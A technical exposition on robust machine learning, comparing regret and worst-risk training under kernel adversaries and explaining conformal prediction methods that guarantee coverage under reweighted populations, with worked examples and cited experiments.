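The first term is the model's squared distance from the correct predictions, and the second is the part of it that remains after adding the best test function to the model. If $\mathcal F$ consists of the differences between the other models in the class and $h$, the second term is the best model's squared distance from the correct predictions, so $V(h)$ equals the regret. The learner minimises the largest violation over a list of known populations.

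When the test functions come from an RKHS and the adversary pays a penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$, the violation has a closed form. For a population with $n$ examples, residuals $\rho_i=y_i-h(x_i)$ and Gram matrix $K$,

$$V(h)=\frac1n\,\rho^\top K\,(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\rho.$$

The vector $K(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\rho$ contains the fitted values from a kernel ridge regression of the residuals on the inputs. The violation therefore measures how much of the model's error is predictable from the inputs.

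If two examples in the same cluster have a kernel value of 1 between them and $\lambda=0.1$, residuals of $1$ and $1$ give a violation of 0.91, while residuals of $1$ and $-1$ give zero. The squared losses are identical in the two cases, so an adversary that uses only the losses cannot distinguish them. However, if the bandwidth is so small that the Gram matrix is the identity, both cases give 0.83, and the kernel adversary is fitting noise again.

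When a kernel adversary gives a region a high weight, the violation there can help show whether a better model would reduce the loss. If the residuals in the region are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the violation averages $\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}\!\big(K(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\big)/n$. With 10,000 examples and a trace of 100, that is 1% of the noise variance. A violation close to this baseline, despite a high loss, suggests noise or missing inputs. A much larger violation means a better model could reduce the loss. If the test functions are richer than the model class, as with a Gaussian kernel and a linear model, the violation also includes error that only a richer model class could remove.

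Hastings and colleagues tested the method on 50 simulated groups. Half followed the curve $x^2$ with heavy noise, and half followed $x^2+1$ with little noise. Worst-risk training fitted a curve close to the noisy groups. Regret training and the moment method both produced a curve about halfway between $x^2$ and $x^2+1$.

They also predicted hair colour in CelebA photographs, with four groups defined by sex and hair colour, and randomised half of the labels in the two dark-haired groups. They measured how far each group's accuracy fell below the best achievable. The largest shortfall was 28.9 percentage points under worst-risk training and 10.0 under both of the other methods. Without the added noise, the moment method did worse than the others, with a shortfall of up to 15.3 points compared with 10.0. (The paper's summary column gives 13.3, but its own figure for blond women is higher.)

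### What regret costs

For a fixed model, the weighted loss is linear in the weights, so a formula or a sort can find the worst weighting. Regret subtracts a minimum of linear functions, so it is convex in the weights, and maximising a convex function is hard in general. One workaround is to fix a rival model $\theta'$ and replace each loss by the difference $\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta')$. The kernel formula then gives the largest advantage the rival can have. Searching over rivals gives only a lower bound on the worst regret, because the search may miss the best one. But a single rival that beats the ordinary model by more than the estimation error is enough to rule out a dominant strategy.

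Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm first trains a reference model for each weighting in a finite list. In every later round, it shifts emphasis towards the weightings with the highest regret and retrains the model. After $T$ rounds, the optimisation error is at most $2B\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal W|/T}$. With 100 weightings and $B=2$, reducing this bound to 0.05 takes about 29,000 rounds, each with a complete training run.

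Later methods need less computation. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and Tu (2023) estimate the lowest achievable risks with stochastic methods and prove that the gradient bias caused by estimation errors stays under control. In the CelebA experiment, regret training took 12.5 hours, including 7.5 for the four reference models, compared with 7.5 hours for the moment method and 4.8 for worst-risk training. The moment method's speed advantage depends on having many groups, and regret training was faster in a simulation with two groups of 1,000 examples.

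Computing regret also requires an accurate estimate of the best achievable loss. If the estimate for the minority in the two-cluster example is 0.85 instead of 0.60, the learner chooses $\theta=0.375$ instead of 0.5, and the minority's true regret rises from 0.25 to 0.39. An equal error in both clusters would not change the learner's choice.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) estimates this loss by nested cross-validation for groups of patients who had different combinations of medical tests. Inner folds select the type of model, and outer folds measure its loss on patients not used in the selection. The paper then lowers the estimate by a margin for sampling error, because too high an estimate makes the learner neglect the group.

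They also prove that, for the same population, recording more tests can only lower the best achievable loss. A group with few informative tests may therefore have a high loss and almost no regret. Training on regret sensibly avoids spending effort on errors that the model can't fix, but a hospital might fix them by ordering another test. Each group's risk is therefore worth reporting alongside its regret.

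Minimising regret instead of worst risk sometimes brings little benefit for the extra effort. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies an adversary that moves data points a limited distance instead of reweighting them. When the model predicts a single number, worst-risk training already achieves the best possible worst-case regret, up to a constant factor. When it predicts many numbers at once and the noise is spread across them, worst-risk training can be worse by a factor that grows with the dimension. Minimising regret avoids this problem, but so does ordinary least squares with a penalty on the largest singular value of the coefficient matrix.

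## Guaranteeing prediction-set coverage under kernel reweightings

A model can express its uncertainty by predicting a set of labels, such as a range of doses, instead of a single label. The aim is then to protect the set's coverage, the probability that it contains the true label. Label noise limits how low the worst-case risk can go, but a set can still reach its target coverage by being wider where labels are noisy.

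Conformal prediction produces such sets from any trained model. It scores each label by how badly the label fits the model's prediction, for example by the absolute error. With 999 held-out examples and a target coverage of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest of their scores. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so the set contains the true label with probability 90% (or slightly more if scores tie). This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces wide sets.

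This is an average over the population. If 80% of patients are under 60 and their coverage is 95%, overall coverage is 90% even if coverage among older patients is only 70%. Guaranteeing 90% at every input is not realistic. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) restates a theorem of Vovk's that, for continuous inputs and numerical labels, any method with that guarantee for every distribution must return sets of infinite length at least 90% of the time.

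### A threshold that varies with the input

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, aim for something in between. Let $c$ be the target coverage and $\hat C(X)$ the prediction set. Coverage of exactly $c$ at every input is equivalent to

$$\mathbb E\big[w(X)\,(\mathbf 1\{Y\in\hat C(X)\}-c)\big]=0\quad\text{for every function }w,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and colleagues require this only for functions in a chosen class. If $w$ is a density ratio, the condition means that coverage is $c$ in the reweighted population. A class that contains only constants gives back ordinary conformal prediction.

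Their method replaces the single threshold with a function $g(x)$ from the same class, fitted by quantile regression. The regression minimises the average pinball loss, which is $c\,(S-g)$ for a score $S$ above the threshold and $(1-c)(g-S)$ for a score below it. At $c=0.9$, a score above the threshold adds nine times as much loss per unit of distance as a score below it, so the constant that minimises the average loss is the 90% quantile.

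At the minimum, moving $g$ slightly in the direction of any $w$ in the class cannot lower the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac1{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}w(X_i)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{S_i\le\hat g(X_i)\}-c\big)=0,$$

apart from a small error due to scores that lie exactly on the threshold. So the weighted share of covered examples is $c$ for every weight function in the class at once.

The sum has $n+1$ terms because the regression includes the new example, whose label is unknown. The method tries each candidate label, refits the threshold with that label's score, and keeps the label if its score is at or below the new threshold. The regression treats the new example like all the others, so the balance across the $n+1$ examples also holds, on average, for the new one.

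Suppose the class consists of all combinations of $d$ fixed functions. For every density ratio $w$ in it, Gibbs and colleagues prove that

$$c\ \le\ \mathbb P_w\big(Y\in\hat C(X)\big)\ \le\ c+\frac{d}{n+1}\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_i w(X_i)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb P_w$ is the probability when the new example comes from the reweighted population. The upper bound also requires the scores to have a continuous distribution at each input. The $d$ appears because a function with $d$ free coefficients can pass exactly through at most $d$ such scores. With five groups, 999 examples and a target of 90%, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of the population lies between 90% and 95%. The groups may overlap, and a randomised version of the method removes the excess.

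### The correction for a kernel class

A Gaussian kernel's function space is too rich for this method without modification. A threshold function from that space can fit every score exactly, including any value guessed for the new score, so the prediction set would contain every label. Gibbs and colleagues therefore write the threshold as $g=g_K+\Phi^\top\beta$, where $g_K$ belongs to the RKHS and $\Phi$ is a short list of features such as a constant and group indicators. They add a penalty $\lambda\|g_K\|^2$ to the regression but do not penalise the coefficients $\beta$.

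The penalty adds a term to the derivative, and that term becomes the error in coverage. For any density ratio $w=w_K+\Phi^\top b$ of the same form,

$$\mathbb P_w\big(Y\in\hat C(X)\big)=c-2\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\langle\hat g_K,w_K\rangle\big]+e.$$

Here $\hat g_K$ is the kernel part of the fitted threshold, $w_K$ is the kernel part of the weight function, and the expectation is over the calibration sample (the held-out examples) and the new input. The last term $e$ is nonnegative and comes from scores exactly on the threshold. It is at most of order $d\log n/(\lambda n)$ times the expected largest weight, where $d$ is now the number of features in $\Phi$, and it is zero in the randomised version. Weightings built only from the features in $\Phi$ have $w_K=0$ and need no correction. A sharply defined group such as "over 60", which a Gaussian kernel leaves out, can therefore get full protection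 if it is included in $\Phi$ as a feature.

For a single bump centred at $x_0$, the reproducing property implies that the correction equals $2\lambda\,\hat g_K(x_0)$ divided by the bump's average height over the population. Coverage falls below the target level where the regression raised the threshold, because the penalty kept the threshold from rising far enough.

For example, suppose two equally large clusters have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first and between 0 and 2 in the second. A single threshold of 1.6 gives 90% coverage overall, but 100% in the first cluster and 80% in the second. With a kernel that is 1 within clusters and 0 between them, a free constant and $\lambda=0.05$, the thresholds in a very large sample become 0.97 and 1.66, and coverage becomes 96.9% and 83.1%. The kernel part of the threshold is 0.346 in the second cluster, so the formula gives a correction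 of $2\times0.05\times0.346/0.5=0.069$, which equals that cluster's shortfall from 90% coverage. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.01 brings coverage to 91.7% and 88.3%.

The formula also gives the worst case over a kernel ball. If the weights are one plus a centred function with norm at most $R$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the correction to $2\lambda R\|\hat g_K\|$. The worst-case function is a positive multiple of $\hat g_K$, so it moves weight to the inputs where the fit raised the threshold most. In the example with $\lambda=0.05$ and $R=1$, the lowest coverage is 85.1%. The ball may include weightings with negative values, and excluding them could only raise this figure.

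Users can estimate the correction by fitting the regression once on the $n$ calibration examples and substituting the result for the expectation. Gibbs and colleagues show that the error of this estimate is of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$, uniformly over weight functions of bounded norm whose mean is not too close to zero, so users may choose the weighting after seeing the fit. The proof assumes that the expected loss is strongly curved near its minimum and that $\lambda$ is fixed in advance.

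### Predicting crime rates

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on data about US communities, predicting the rate of violent crime from population size, unemployment, income, age and racial make-up. Each of 200 random splits had 650 communities for training a linear model, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. The target coverage was 90%. The free features were a constant and the percentages of four racial groups, and a Gaussian kernel was defined on all the inputs.

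The method reached the target under the uniform weighting and when communities were weighted by each of the four percentages, while ordinary conformal prediction reached it only under the uniform weighting. For Gaussian bumps, the estimated corrections indicated coverage below 90% in older communities and above 90% in those with high incomes. Gibbs and colleagues checked two of these bumps on the test data, and the estimates closely matched the actual coverage. Scores on the threshold caused an error of about half a percentage point.

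Both bumps were wide, with an effective sample size of about 275 out of 694, so the check does not test small groups. Gibbs and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the calibration data, which violates the theorem's assumptions but apparently did no harm. A rival method that gives more weight to calibration examples near the new input missed the target by similar amounts, but its theory does not provide an estimate of the error.

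### SpeedCP

For the kernel version, Gibbs and colleagues prove that a binary search over the new example's score finds the cutoff. This is slow because each new input needs its own search, and each step of the search needs a new kernel regression.

*SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated fits. In a kernel quantile regression, all examples with scores above the threshold share one known coefficient and all those below it share another, so only the coefficients of the few examples exactly on the threshold need to be solved for. As the new example's score increases, these coefficients change linearly until an example joins or leaves the threshold. SpeedCP jumps from one such event to the next and stops at the cutoff. It follows a similar path in $\lambda$ to tune the penalty.

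The table shows results for three molecular properties with a target of 90%, averaged over 50 random samples of 2,000 molecules. The kernel compares molecules by three summary features taken from a neural network.

| Dataset | Time, original method | Time, SpeedCP | Set size, original method | Set size, SpeedCP | Set size, single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 1,531 s | 31 s | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
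| QM7b | 1,890 s | 33 s | 1.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ESOL | 625 s | 15 s | 2.68 | 1.79 | 1.80 |

SpeedCP was 40 to 57 times as fast as the original method and produced smaller prediction sets. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in size to the original method's solver, which returned only approximate solutions. Both methods solve the same kind of regression, so the difference doesn't reflect a different guarantee. SpeedCP's sets were about as large as those from a single threshold, which takes less than a hundredth of a second but gave too little coverage in some regions.

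The scaling of the penalty matters when implementing the correction. SpeedCP uses $\frac\lambda2\|g_K\|^2$, which halves the correction to $\lambda\,\mathbb E[\langle\hat g_K,w_K\rangle]$, but its printed coverage theorem keeps the factor of two.

### Weights that depend on the label

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the approach to weight functions $w(x,y)$, so it can also cover shifts in the labels. Each weight function is a combination of $d$ bounded functions of the input and the label. The bounded functions can be group indicators or, if the data don't record the groups, the probabilities that an example belongs to each group. The threshold then depends on the candidate label as well as the input.

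The method fits one quantile regression on the calibration data and uses it for every new input. If the scores have a continuous distribution given the $d$ functions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration sample, every density ratio $w$ in the class satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb P_w(Y\in\hat C(X))-c\big|\le\max w\,\Big(A\sqrt{\frac dn}+\frac dn+\max(c,1-c)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}n}\Big),$$

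where $A$ is a constant that the theorem does not specify. For weights on inputs alone, no method can improve on the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 10,000 examples, $c=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term in the brackets is 0.027, but the unknown constant means that users can't turn the bound into a numerical certificate. A second version refits for each new example, as Gibbs and colleagues do, and has an average error of order $d/n$.

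A small number of fixed functions can't single out noisy examples as the joint adversaries in earlier sections could, so a small $d$ limits the damage an adversary can do. Bairaktari and colleagues don't prove a theorem for an RKHS. Using a kernel would require approximating it with a fixed number of features, each of which counts towards $d$.

In tests on incomes in up to 31 US states, the method had the smallest average deviation from target coverage across states, without seeing which state each person lived in. The calibration set contained 4,000 people per state. In a test on detecting toxic comments, the method did best when the 16 groups averaged more than 500 calibration examples each, but a simpler method with one threshold per label did better when they averaged 250.

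### Comparison with a worst-risk bound

A worst-risk bound applies to a fixed model, whose risk is higher on harder populations. To keep coverage at its target, prediction sets instead get wider on those populations. Users therefore can't tell from coverage alone whether the predictions are useful, and should report set size too. When the threshold depends only on the input, they can compute the average set size under any reweighting without new labels.

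The earlier worst-risk bound also holds with probability $1-\delta$ over the sample, whereas the guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues is an average over calibration samples, so coverage with one particular sample can be lower. Even for a single threshold set at the 90% quantile of 1,000 scores, Duchi's simplest bound guarantees, with 95% probability, only 86.1% coverage.

Duchi also proves that a single ordinary quantile regression gives a high-probability coverage guarantee for all non-negative weightings in a $d$-dimensional class. For a group with share $p$, coverage falls short by at most order $\sqrt{c(1-c)\,d\log n/(np)}$. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, however, ordinary quantile regression fell noticeably below the target coverage when $d$ was 5% to 10% of $n$, while their own method stayed close to it.

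To guarantee coverage over a kernel ball with high probability, one can fix the threshold function and count each miss on fresh data as a loss of one. The earlier worst-risk bound then applies.

| | Kernel worst risk | Coverage over an RKHS | Kandinsky conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Model, kernel and radius | Score, kernel, penalty and target | Score, $d$ weight functions and target |
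| Probability over samples | At least $1-\delta$ | Average over samples | At least $1-\delta$ |
| Shifts covered | Density ratios in the ball | Any density ratio in the class, with its own correction | Density ratios that combine the $d$ functions |
| What a user can report | Upper bound on the loss | Estimated coverage for each shift, with set sizes | Target coverage, with an error of known order |

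If unlabelled data from the new population are available, it may be enough to correct for that one shift. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, weight the calibration inputs so that their kernel average is close to that of the new inputs. On molecular data, this reduced the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. An extension applies the correction only where the two populations overlap enough.

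*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) also protects coverage over a ball of distributions, one that allows small changes to every example and arbitrary changes to a limited share of them. If that share is 5%, keeping 90% coverage requires a threshold calibrated for 95%. But a ball large enough to let the share of patients over 60 rise from 20% to 60% also lets 40% of examples become arbitrarily bad, so no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage. The kernel-distance ball has the same drawback. The method of Gibbs and colleagues guarantees 90% for the same shift if the class includes an indicator for each age group and labels still depend on the inputs in the same way.
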